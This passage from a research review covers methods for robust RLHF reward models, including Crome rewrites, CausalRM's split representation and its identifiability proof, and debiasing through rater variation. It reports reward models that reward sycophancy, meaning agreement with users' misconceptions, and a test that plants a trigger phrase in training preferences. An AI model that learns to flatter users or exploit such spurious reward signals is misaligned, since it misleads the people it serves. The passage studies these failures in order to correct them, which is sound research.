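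The method assumes that the listed qualities cause a good score and that all other features are spurious, so nobody has to list the spurious ones. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the error in estimating the effect of each quality grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. One condition is that changing a causal quality never changes a spurious feature.

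These are the results on RewardBench for one of the models they trained:

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome's average lead over RRM ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points across six combinations of base model and reward model type. In this rerun, RRM lowered accuracy on safety and raised it on reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the reverse, so RRM's effects on individual categories seem to depend on the training data.

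Some of Crome's advantage may come from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that wrote the edits. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma-3-27B instead, the average was 85.2%, still above RRM's 82.5%. But Gemma-3-27B is also much larger than the 9-billion-parameter reward model, so its knowledge could still explain some of the advantage.

### Biases in the edits themselves

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites are imperfect. Making a response clearer may also make it longer, which breaks the condition in their proof. If improved versions tend to be longer than the originals and worsened ones shorter, training on the new comparisons teaches the reward model to score longer responses higher. The ties are meant to counteract this, because they include the same pairs under an unrelated prompt. Adding ties improved accuracy over training on the rewrites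 alone.

The editing model may also make biased judgements. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a language model that had been given written principles. The principles explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model gave it a positive weight. The remedy was to require weights of zero or less for undesirable behaviours, so a person has to specify which behaviours are undesirable.

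*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two language models to score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changes the intended feature and preserves the rest. This is useful, but if the models share the editor's biases, they might overlook the same unintended changes.

### A reward model with a two-part code

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, return to splitting the representation. Their method, CausalRM, turns a language model's representation h of a prompt and response into a causal part z_c, with 128 numbers, and a non-causal part z_n, with 512. The score depends only on z_c. The encoder minimises

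L_pref + λ₁·KL_c + λ₂·KL_n + λ₃·‖h − ĥ‖² − λ₄·L_adv

L_pref is the usual preference loss, computed from z_c. The two KL terms limit how much information z_c and z_n can each hold, and the next term is the error in rebuilding h from both. L_adv is the loss of an adversary that tries to predict the preferences from z_n. Training involves no swapping, and because L_adv is subtracted, the encoder learns to make the adversary fail.

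This objective has the same weakness as CaMIB's because it pushes predictive biased features, such as length, out of the part meant to hold them. Only the limit on information discourages encoding length in z_c, and that limit applies equally to a robust feature that predicts just as well.

The experiments went better than this suggests. Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 83.0% to 85.6% for maths and from 59.7% to 62.3% for dialogue. In another test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, so when only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was preferred 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model but only 1.7 points for CausalRM,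 to 70.6%.

CausalRM's accuracy in this test was 67.3% without the adversary and 46.0% without either limit on information. These components evidently matter, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how well z_c or z_n predicts the phrase, so it is unclear whether the split put the phrase in the intended part.

The CausalRM experiments did include an intervention on a robust feature, the correctness of an answer. When the correct final answer to a maths problem was replaced with a wrong one and nothing else was changed, CausalRM's score fell 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. CausalRM was therefore more responsive to correctness, although this too is weak evidence about what z_n contains.

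### The identifiability theorem

Yang and colleagues also prove that the causal features are identifiable up to an invertible transformation, which may mix them together but loses nothing. They assume that the causal and non-causal features together determine the representation reversibly, and that the link between the causal features and the reward is the same in every environment. Environments may differ only in the non-causal features. Three further assumptions do most of the work:

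- **Varied environments:** any event that depends on the non-causal features, such as "the response is long", has different probabilities in at least two environments.
- **Invariance:** the learned code has the same distribution in every environment.
- **Minimal sufficiency:** the causal features contain everything needed to predict the reward and nothing superfluous, and the learned code is also sufficient to predict it.

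The proof has two steps. First, the learned code can depend only on the causal features. If it depended on length, some set of code values would correspond to an event that depends on length. By the first assumption, the probability of that event would differ between two environments, which contradicts invariance. Second, the code must keep distinct values of the causal features separate. If it merged two of them, it would be a shorter summary that still predicted the reward, which contradicts minimal sufficiency.

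The first assumption is very strong, and real data could satisfy it only approximately. If length varies continuously, then for any two environments, some range of lengths contains exactly half of the responses in each. A code that recorded only whether a response fell in that range would be invariant but still depend on length. For any finite number of environments, such a code can be built in the same way from several separate ranges.

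### Whether preference data meet the assumptions

CausalRM's experiments do not test the theorem, because each task used a single preference dataset and the training objective does not compare environments or enforce invariance. Yang and colleagues suggest using several environments in future work.

Researchers could treat different sources of comparisons as environments. The collection used by Liu and colleagues combines eight sources, including general conversation, safety questions and reasoning problems. But the theorem allows only the non-causal features to differ between environments, and these sources probably differ in response quality as well as in length and style. If one source has more correct answers than another, even a perfect causal code will have a different distribution in each.

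The link between quality and reward may also change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in raters' state can bias their judgements, and that a reward model can learn this bias. If the same person would rate the same response differently in another session, the reward depends on more than the response's causal features.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove two results in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. The first shows that if a stand-in for the bias is recorded, such as response length, the features independent of that stand-in are identifiable. The second applies when nobody records the bias but several people rate the responses, and each person's rating is a weighted sum of some of the hidden features. If the weights vary enough between people, the features that all of them use are identifiable.

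These shared features are the robust ones only if every rater uses all the robust features and no biased feature influences every rater. Ng and colleagues note that a spurious factor used by everyone would be indistinguishable from a causal one. This is a serious problem for length and sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes human preferences as systematically confounded by length, and cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of what people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that for a substantial share of questions containing a misconception, reward models give higher average scores to responses that agree with it than to those that correct it.

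Adding more raters with the same preference would not help, so someone has to decide whether the preference is a bias. For length, the answer depends on the prompt, because people sometimes want a detailed response. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two ways of removing the influence of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.
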